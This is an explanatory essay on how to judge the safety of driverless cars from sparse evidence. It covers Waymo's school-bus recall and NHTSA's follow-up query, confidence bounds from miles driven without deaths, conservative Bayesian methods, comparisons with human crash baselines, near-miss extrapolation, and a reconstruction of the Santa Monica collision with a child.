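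Fleet growth also matters, because more cars encounter more buses. Waymo's December recall covered 3,067 fifth-generation driving systems, and NHTSA gives 3,871 for the construction-zone recall the following June, an increase of 26%. If each car encountered as many buses as before, an unchanged fault would have produced about 2.1 citations a week instead of 1.65. About six weeks without a citation would then have been as informative as seven with the smaller fleet.

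Fleet size is only a rough guide to exposure, though, because the national total does not show how many cars were in Austin or how often they drove near schools. The best measure is the number of times a car met a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked Waymo to give for every vehicle. Waymo has publicly reported "thousands" of encounters a week across the country. If the number were 3,000, then 1.65 citations a week would mean one in about 1,800 encounters, and ruling out a quarter of that rate would take about 22,000 encounters without a citation. A test that counts encounters needs no correction for holidays or fleet growth, because the count stops when school buses aren't running and rises faster when the fleet grows.

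An outsider can still make a rough comparison for Austin without the encounter data. The table includes all known violations, not only those Waymo linked to the fault, and the number of school weeks is estimated from a typical Texas calendar.

| Period | Known violations | School weeks | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 | About 12.5 | 1.5 |
| 18 November 2025 to 25 March 2026 | 7 | About 14 | 0.5 |
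| April to early November 2026 | None, according to Waymo | About 20 | 0 |

If the underlying rate had stayed the same in November, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 7 would occur less than 1% of the time. So the update probably helped, and violations fell by roughly two thirds. The comparison is misleading if Waymo also started driving less near schools, or if the list of later violations is incomplete.

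The last row comes from a November 2026 statement by Waymo, quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. At the winter's rate of 0.5 a week, 20 school weeks without a citation would be almost impossible by chance, so something else must have improved in the spring, though the statement does not describe what changed. If the statement is accurate, it is much stronger evidence of a working fix than anything Waymo had when it filed the recall, and it would rule out a rate above about a tenth of the original.

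### What the regulator's new query means

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said it opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will also try to determine what caused the later incidents.

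The update may have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout ended, and about 34 school weeks passed between then and the query. If the rate had fallen to a third of its old level and stayed there, 56% of the incidents would still have come after the update. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Bot Mutiny's account of the agency's filing, reports that the filing lists eight citations from the Austin district but keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

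The query is still justified, because Waymo said it had fixed a defect and cars with the fix kept passing school buses. Even if they did so less often, someone has to find out why.

### Why cars still passed buses

The fix may have failed, and updated cars may still have driven on because their software classed them as obstructions. The incident of 19 December fits this explanation. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a car that slowed but did not stop completely as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The first event in the recall report also involved a car that slowed and then drove on. But a car that had not recognised the bus's signals might look the same on video. Waymo should be able to tell from the logs whether the car had been classed as an obstruction, but it has not published them.

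There is better evidence that other causes produced the same outcome. One is the wrong answer on 12 January, and others seem to be older than the August release that Waymo recalled. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six violations in Atlanta from May to 11 November 2025, so the cases in May came about three months before that release. In Austin, Waymo attributed at most 12 of the district's 19 violations to the fault, which leaves at least seven without a public explanation. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that some of the cars there did not stop for the bus at all. Waymo's interest in light patterns also suggests that its cars had trouble recognising when a bus's signals were active, which the hotfix's change of priorities would not have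 fixed.

Better reporting could also make a fix look worse than it is. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the Austin district searched its bus videos for Waymos only after the Atlanta incident, and its drivers had reported nothing. This helps explain why the problem seemed to appear suddenly in autumn 2025. It does not explain the later violations in Austin, because the district had installed cameras on all 519 buses in 2024. The cameras automatically send footage to a contractor, and school police decide which cases deserve a citation.

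The federal count is more open to this effect. NHTSA's investigation began with one news report, and the agency then required Waymo to hand over the complaints, field reports and citations it knew of. Once police, parents and engineers were looking for these incidents, a new one was more likely to be counted than one from the previous spring. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's total had also risen to nine by late January, but it does not give dates for the extra three incidents.

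The hotfix most likely removed much of one fault and left others in place. NHTSA could test this by sorting the incidents after 17 November by cause. If most involved the software judging that its car was in the way, the fix failed. If most involved wrong answers from assistants or signals that the software did not recognise, Waymo repaired what it said it would but described the defect too narrowly.

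### Waymo's case and the district's

Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. This may well be true. Austin issues more than 7,000 citations a year for passing school buses, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo. But to prove it, Waymo would have to show how often its cars and human drivers each pass a bus per encounter. Its Safety Board reviewed figures on human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not include them. Even a favorable comparison would not show whether the fix worked, because a car can be better than the average driver and still have a defect that its maker knows how to remove.

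The district replies that about 98% of the drivers it cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, while Waymo received two dozen. This is not a fair comparison of skill, because one commuter meets few school buses and a fleet meets them all day. But the district has a point about correcting mistakes, because Waymo's cars were still getting citations four months after the company had installed its remedy.

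Waymo's refusal to suspend service in school hours is hard to defend on the evidence it had at the time. When it announced the recall on 5 December, its updated cars had driven for fewer than two school weeks and had already passed another bus. But the district was asking for a guarantee, which no amount of testing can provide, and a full suspension would have kept the cars from meeting the buses needed to test the fix. Waymo could have put safety drivers in its Austin cars during those hours and counted how often the drivers had to brake for a bus. The software would then have met enough buses to show whether it worked, with someone in the car to stop it if it did not.

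## What can be inferred from very few accidents

About seven school weeks were enough to test the school-bus fix because Waymo's cars had been receiving more than one citation a week. Deaths are much rarer, at about one for every 90 million miles Americans drive. So an operator can go a long time without a death and still not know whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

### The rule of three

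Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves

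*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Under the rule of three, if no failures occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

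The figure of 275 million miles is for the easiest case, in which there are no deaths. If a fleet's true death rate equals the human one, estimating it to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution in such calculations, because it is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly matters when the expected count is 96, and it does not affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the exact formula. But for a fleet with two or three deaths, analysts should use exact limits. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

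### The miles driven so far

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It had been driving over 4 million miles a week in the preceding months, so the total had probably passed 350 million by early December. The cars covered most of this distance in commercial service. Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that test driving could not supply the evidence before the public started using the cars.

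The total of 271.3 million miles is close to 275 million, but it includes a death. *Data*, a Tucson news article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. An analyst has to count this death even if Waymo was not at fault, because the human figure also includes deaths in which a driver was blameless. With one death, the upper bound is 4.7 ÷ 271.3 million, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human figure of 1.09.

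However, 1.09 is too strict a benchmark for this count. It counts each death once, even if three cars were involved, and divides by the miles of all cars, whereas an operator counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A like-for-like comparison requires the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counts 4,895 such vehicles in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, on non-freeway roads in the urban areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

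If the true expected number of deaths is six, the chance of seeing one or none is about 2%, and the chance of two or fewer is about 6%. The result therefore passes the usual 5% test with one death but not with two. The Tucson article covers only one year of federal reports, so any earlier deaths would raise the count. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately.

### Why a software release restarts the count

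The rule of three assumes the same failure rate in every mile, but a robotaxi company changes its software every few weeks, and each change may alter the rate. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and a release stays in service for six weeks. If nobody dies in those 12 million miles, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 12 million, or 25 deaths per 100 million miles, over twenty times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. At 4 million miles a week, the bound is still more than eleven times the human rate.

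A release ten times as deadly as human drivers could pass this test. It would cause an average of 1.3 deaths in 12 million miles, with a 27% chance of causing none.

An analyst can use the miles from earlier releases as evidence about the current one only by assuming that the current release is no more dangerous. The August 2025 release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses shows that this assumption can be false for at least one kind of failure. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) add in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a redesign after a fatal accident can make the data on deaths obsolete, which would leave the company with no record to prove that the redesigned car is better.

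Waymo defends pooling its miles by arguing that splitting them would leave too few in each group, and that researchers routinely pool several manufacturers' systems when they study automatic emergency braking. This is a good defence for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but a poor one for judging whether the current software is safe. For that, Waymo relies on other evidence, including simulation and a written safety case for each release.

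### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a car before it drives on public roads. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But nobody knows enough to specify the whole distribution, so the analyst has to invent some of its details. When the data contain few or no failures, those details can determine the conclusion.

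Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* with a three-step method called conservative Bayesian inference. In their main example, a company wants to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

1. **State only what the evidence supports.** The company designed its cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers. From its simulations and checks, it is 90% confident that it succeeded. It makes no claim about how the other 10% is spread.
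2. **Find the worst prior that fits this belief.** For a record with no deaths, this prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the design goal, the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose, because it is the most likely to complete a long test without a death.
3. **Update this prior with the test miles.** After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers is

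0.9*e*^(−*gn*) ÷ [0.9*e*^(−*gn*) + 0.1*e*^(−*hn*)],

where *g* is the design goal and *h* the human rate, both in deaths per mile. This reaches 95% at about 69 million miles, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock's method requires. If the company starts out only 10% confident, it needs 476 million miles.

In the first case, nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. The company starts out 90% confident, and 69 million miles raise that to 95%. The 12 million miles of a single six-week release would raise it only to 91%. A regulator should therefore examine the source of the 90% more closely than the miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this initial confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that stops the car safely, if the backup does not use machine learning and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They would also consider how often similar systems that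 passed similar checks turned out to be free of faults, but robotaxis have too short a history to provide many such cases. A backup system can also cause harm. In the Cruise collision, the car dragged the pedestrian while carrying out a safety manoeuvre.

After a single death, the company with 90% prior confidence would need far more miles to reach 95%, about 1.6 billion by the same formula. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate the analyst considers physically possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per million billion miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car belongs to the other 10%. This seems too harsh, because the answer now depends on a limit that nobody can check. If the limit were a thousand times higher, the requirement would fall to about 0.9 billion miles.

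Zhao and colleagues show that the most conservative prior for one question is not the most conservative for another. An analyst who finds the most conservative prior for testing whether the rate is below the human rate, and reuses it to estimate the average rate, will get an answer that is too optimistic.

### Changed systems and failures that come together

The same paper extends the method to a car that changes after testing. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence. The company replaces it with version B, which it believes is no worse. If the company were certain of this, A's miles would be enough for B too. If it is 99% sure, B needs another 19 million miles without a death. If it is 80% sure, B needs 170 million, far more than A did.

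Surprisingly, B needs more miles than a car with no predecessor. This is because the company had a direct argument that A met its design goal, but its only argument for B is the comparison with A. If it can also make the direct argument for B, it should. The same calculation applies if a company moves the same car to a new city and believes the roads there are no more dangerous.

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 19 million miles in about five weeks, so a company could realistically collect them before the next release. But the company would have to be 99% sure that each release was no worse than the last, and a company that has recalled several releases has little basis for that confidence.

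*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes several later extensions. One combines a car's record before a change with the prior confidence that it has no faults, to support claims when there is little data from after the change. Another, by Bishop and colleagues, ties the method to a staged rollout, in which the company first exposes only a little traffic to the risk and each period without an accident justifies a larger stage.

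Other work estimates how much analysts overstate their confidence if failures are not independent. Failures in a robotaxi fleet are often linked, because one storm can affect hundreds of cars at once. If a fleet has driven 271 million miles but been through only 40 serious storms, its evidence about floods is closer to 40 trials than to 271 million. Forty storms without a death would put an upper bound of 3 in 40, or about 1 in 13, on the share of storms that are fatal.

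Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when the log is too coarse. They consider a monitor that watches the driving software and can override it. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not or by staying silent when it should act, and the second failure is usually far more dangerous. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two of each kind. Many logs would record only the four errors. The paper proves bounds on the confidence an assessor can justify with and without the missing detail, and shows that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

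Better logging only partly solves this. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, someone has to work out, usually by simulation, whether there would have been a crash without the braking. The paper does not model errors in that judgement.

### Driverless and human crash rates

Crashes that injure somebody are far more common than fatal ones, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. The most useful number is how many crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The table gives this number for Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The expected numbers come from Waymo, except the one for fatal crashes, which comes from Teoh and colleagues' data. The ranges are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

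| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | 86% (74% to 94%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Head-on crash with an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | 31% (68% lower to 31% higher) |
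| Fatal crash | About 6 | At least 1 | Too few to judge |

Three serious crashes are enough for a firm conclusion because human drivers would have had about 58, but nine head-on crashes are too close to the 13 that human drivers would have had.

Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and lists a 100% reduction for each city. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so a record of zero there would be extremely unlikely if Waymo's fleet were no better than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet no better than them would have a 15% chance of having none.

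The figure of three serious crashes may rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists it as unknown until the report arrives. Its earlier analysis, at about 170 million miles, gave a reduction of 92%, which also implies roughly three crashes. Waymo therefore seems to have had no serious crashes in the next 100 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about 20. Late police reports may be part of the explanation. Even if the true number were six, the reduction would still be about 90%.

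Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, provide a more independent check. To correct for the different reporting thresholds, they read the federal report of every driverless and test-car crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the 736 crashes they kept. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% range, 60% to 75%). Crashes with a nonfatal injury were 81% less frequent (range, 68% to 89%).

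The study could not determine whether Waymo's rates of pedestrian and cyclist crashes were lower or higher than those of human drivers. Waymo had one pedestrian crash, and its true rate could have been anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. It had three cyclist crashes, slightly more than expected at the human rate.

All of this evidence comes from Waymo, the only American operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, and neither comparison covers freeways. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, using a language model to classify the reports. Crashes involving a single vehicle or a turn across another car's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car was struck about eight times as often as it ran into the other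 vehicle. The method covers every operator that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers.

### Disputes over the human baseline

Crash rates are higher in a city centre than in its suburbs, so a human benchmark depends heavily on the area it covers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo weights the human data towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes across the whole urban area.

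The choice of benchmark changes the conclusion for cyclists but not for pedestrians. On Teoh and colleagues' baseline, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, still far more than Waymo's seven. The same baseline gives about 14 cyclist crashes, and Waymo's nine is not clearly fewer. Waymo's benchmark is probably more accurate, because its cars spend much of their time in dense areas with many cyclists, but the finding on cyclists depends on the company's weighting. Waymo publishes the data behind the weighting, so outsiders can check it.

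The correction for unreported injuries matters less. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction shrinks from 82% to 74%.

People also disagree about which human drivers to compare with. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average car, which is 12 years old. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that used recent models as a second baseline. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models and 92% fewer than all vehicles, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference, at least for claims. Nobody has an equally good baseline for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive.

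Hunter College's transportation programme and the advocacy group Open Plans concluded in a report that Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes replied that a single incident makes up a third of the case, which implies about three crashes. With so few, a measured ratio of 1.5 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the report does not show whether Waymo is more or less dangerous than ride-hail drivers.

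Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Among the more severe crashes that Jang analysed, somebody was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers, 28% of those involving driverless cars, and 44% of those involving driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a strong reply, so the airbag figure is the better one to quote.

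Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers don't include them either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a driver who swerved around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo would not count this crash if nothing touched its car. Crash rates also leave out the times a Waymo passed a school bus, entered a freeway closure or delayed an ambulance, unless somebody was hit.

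### Many causes that each occur once

After a failure, engineers find the cause and remove it. This works well when a few causes produce most of the failures, but badly when the failures have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of them comes from many causes that are each very rare.

Suppose a fleet has one serious failure per million miles, and ten causes each produce one failure every 10 million miles. After 100 million miles, engineers have seen about ten failures from each cause. If they fix all ten causes, the failures stop.

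In the second version, 10,000 causes each produce a failure once in 10 billion miles. After 100 million miles, engineers have again seen about 100 failures, but nearly every one had a different cause. They fix all of these causes perfectly. About 9,900 causes remain, so the failure rate has fallen by 1%. The next 100 million miles will bring about 99 failures, even though none of the failures they fixed will happen again.

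Real fleets probably have a mixture of common and rare causes of failure. If half the failures come from ten common causes and half from 5,000 rare ones, the failure rate falls by half after the first round of fixes and then hardly changes. Managers who extrapolate from the early improvement will greatly overestimate later gains.

The second version also leaves almost no room for regressions. Together, a hundred successful fixes prevent one failure per 100 million miles. If one of them also introduces a fault that causes one failure per 100 million miles, the overall failure rate stays the same.

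Engineers can estimate how likely the next failure is to have a cause they have not seen before. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed in 1953 that the chance of the next event being of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events seen. If a company has recorded 100 failures and 50 of them had a cause that appeared only once, the chance that its next failure will have a new cause is about one half. This estimate depends on how finely engineers divide the causes, so using the category "flooded road" will give a different result from using "flooded road under a bridge, approached at normal speed".

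The main objection to the example is that it treats every cause as separate, when some fixes remove many causes at once. Uber's software fix after the Tempe crash protected against every confusing object that moves steadily into the car's path, not only people pushing bicycles. If each of the 100 fixes in the second version also removed 20 related causes, the failure rate would fall by about 19% instead of 1%. Retraining on a whole category of failures can have a similar effect, as it did for the robot in the simulated offices. A general rule, such as staying still after hitting anything that might be a person, can also cover situations nobody has listed.

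Waymo's record contains evidence both for and against the view that its fixes generalise. Its crash rates stayed low as it moved into new cities, which would be hard to explain if its engineers had only been fixing one street scene at a time. But its June update for construction zones did not keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. A company that claims a fix generalises should test it on similar failures that its engineers did not use to design it. Because the company has so few accidents of its own, those failures have to come from elsewhere.

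## Learning from near misses, reconstructions and other operators

An organisation that has had few accidents can study each one more closely, or it can study accidents that nearly happened. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes both strategies. In the first, people examine many aspects of one event, including decisions that did not affect the outcome, and collect several interpretations of it. The federal investigation of the Tempe crash worked roughly this way, drawing findings about software, staffing and state oversight from a single death. In the second, people work out what almost happened and treat it as additional experience.

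March and colleagues acknowledge that neither strategy guarantees valid knowledge. An organisation usually has to agree on what an event meant before it can act, but its members can agree on a wrong interpretation. This danger is greater with imagined events, because there is less evidence to contradict a mistaken account.

### Extrapolating from close calls to crashes

Engineers need a measure of how close an encounter came to a collision before they can count near misses. A common one is time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 12 metres behind a cyclist and travelling 6 metres per second faster, the time to collision is two seconds. Engineers choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, search the logs for every encounter that fell below it, and record the lowest value in each.

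They can then estimate how often such encounters would end in a crash, using extreme value theory. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from smaller ones. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to traffic by fitting a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the lowest times to collision. A crash corresponds to a time of zero, so the curve gives the chance that an encounter below the threshold becomes a crash:

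(1 + ξ*u* ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ),

where *u* is the threshold, σ describes how far below it the encounters typically fall, and ξ describes how quickly the most extreme encounters thin out. Multiplying this chance by the number of encounters gives the expected number of crashes. The method needs no crash records, which makes it attractive for a fleet that has hardly any.

The answer is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 encounters below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3 seconds.

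| ξ | Expected crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 3.2 |
| −0.10 | 1.0 |
| −0.15 | 0.1 |
| −0.20 | 0 |

With 1,000 encounters, chance variation alone can move the estimate of ξ by about 0.06 in either direction. The estimate of σ tends to move the opposite way, which partly offsets this, but the forecast could still easily be several times too high or too low.

A larger problem is that the method assumes near misses and crashes have the same causes. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 encounters involve cars that brake late when another driver cuts in, and ten involve cars that do not detect a pedestrian and so do not brake. The 990 determine the shape of the curve, which might predict one crash. But if half of the other ten cars hit the pedestrian, there are five crashes. None of the incidents Uber had recorded before the Tempe crash involved a car hitting a person.

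Engineers can test the assumption by sorting the near misses by cause and forecasting the number of crashes from each. They can then compare the forecast with the actual number for a type of crash that is common enough to count, such as minor bumps in slow traffic. A good match would support the method for that type, but not for crashes in which the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian.

Time to collision also misses some dangerous events. When a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and no child is in the road, nothing is on a collision course with the car. An operator therefore needs other measures, such as the number of cars that moved while a stop arm was out.

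### How near misses make people take more risks

People may become less careful after a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the statistical risk has not changed. In one of their experiments, participants decided whether to keep driving an imaginary Mars rover in conditions that could break a wheel. Everyone saw the same failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses was more willing to drive on.

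Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports on studies in which people who had experienced a near miss involving a flood or possible hurricane took fewer precautions against the next one. The studies included risk experts as well as the general public, so professional training does not seem to prevent this.

The effect can reverse if people notice how close the harm came. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as a sign that the system can cope, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. People given information that highlights the harm are more likely to take precautions. People also differ in which way they tend to interpret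 near misses, and *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency. The scores predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario, so a safety committee's reaction to an incident may depend partly on who sits on it.

The wording of an incident report can therefore affect what a company does next. "The car passed a school bus and there was no collision" may lead readers to see the event as a sign of resilience. "The car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road" describes one of the Austin violations and is much harder to dismiss. A report form could include a question about what would have happened if the other person had arrived a second earlier or later.

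Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes justified. If a car detects a cyclist early and stops with two metres to spare, the event is some evidence that the braking works. If the car fails to detect the cyclist, who has to swerve around it, the event is evidence of a fault. Near-miss reports should record whether a safeguard or luck prevented harm.

Waymo has used its own close calls in this way, simulating what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports the simulated contacts together with the real ones. In three real or simulated events, a pedestrian or cyclist struck a Waymo at low speed after it had slowed and stopped in a way they may not have expected. Each event was minor, but together they suggest that a cautious stop can surprise people.

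### The Santa Monica collision

In a reconstruction, investigators replay a real event with one element changed, such as the driver. They have to decide how far back to begin. Everything before the starting point stays the same in both versions, so the comparison cannot show whether any of it mattered. A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how much the choice of starting point can affect the result.

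The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo hitting a child on Friday 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., the car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

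She had come from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, this would probably have been a near miss.

The car stopped almost immediately after the impact. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed it to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. On this account, the response after the impact was much better than Cruise's in 2023, when the car moved before a remote assistant could connect.

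The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph, the car would have left that zone about two seconds before the impact.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to come out from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrates its system's "material safety benefit".

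NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is also examining the car's speed and its response after the impact.

### How the starting point decides the comparison

Waymo did not name the model in its statement, but its usual benchmark is NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that the model driver responds faster when a surprise develops quickly. Their implementation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best, which no real driver can do. NIEON is a demanding standard for reactions because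 no human is this attentive all the time.

However, the model applies only once another road user has done something surprising. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) distinguish avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun, and study only the second. In 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal collisions, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model driver removed 84%. These figures don't measure how often either would have got into such a conflict.

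In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that a careful driver near a school would have become more cautious before the girl came into view. He says a child appearing between stopped cars at drop-off time is not unusual. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

A rough calculation supports his argument. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. In slowing from 17 to 6 mph, the Waymo reduced it by

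17² − 6² = 253.

A car that began braking at the same place from any speed below √253 (about 15.9) mph would therefore have stopped before it reached her. The first two rows of the table give Waymo's figures. The other rows are estimates that assume the girl appears when the car is the same distance away, and that the human takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s².

| Driver | Speed when she appears | Speed at impact |
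|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | About 14 mph |
| Waymo, still at the school zone's limit | 15 mph | Stops in time |
| Attentive human who has slowed for the school | 12 mph | Stops in time |
| Attentive human at the posted limit | 25 mph | 25 mph |

Waymo's claim is plausible if the human was driving at the same speed, and a driver doing 25 mph would probably have hurt the girl far more. But neither a slightly slower Waymo nor a human who had slowed to 12 mph would have hit her. The comparison should start when the queue and the school came into view, since both were visible before she was.

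It would then need evidence of how people drive there. Koopman describes how a careful driver should drive, but many parents may pass that queue at 25 mph. Investigators could measure human drivers' speeds on 24th Street on ordinary school mornings and compare them with Waymos' speeds there.

NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars determine the speed limit in a school zone and how often each car has driven through one. Waymo replied, but the public copy of its letter leaves out the answers. The Straits Times mentioned the investigation in November 2026 without giving an outcome.

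### Simulating rare events

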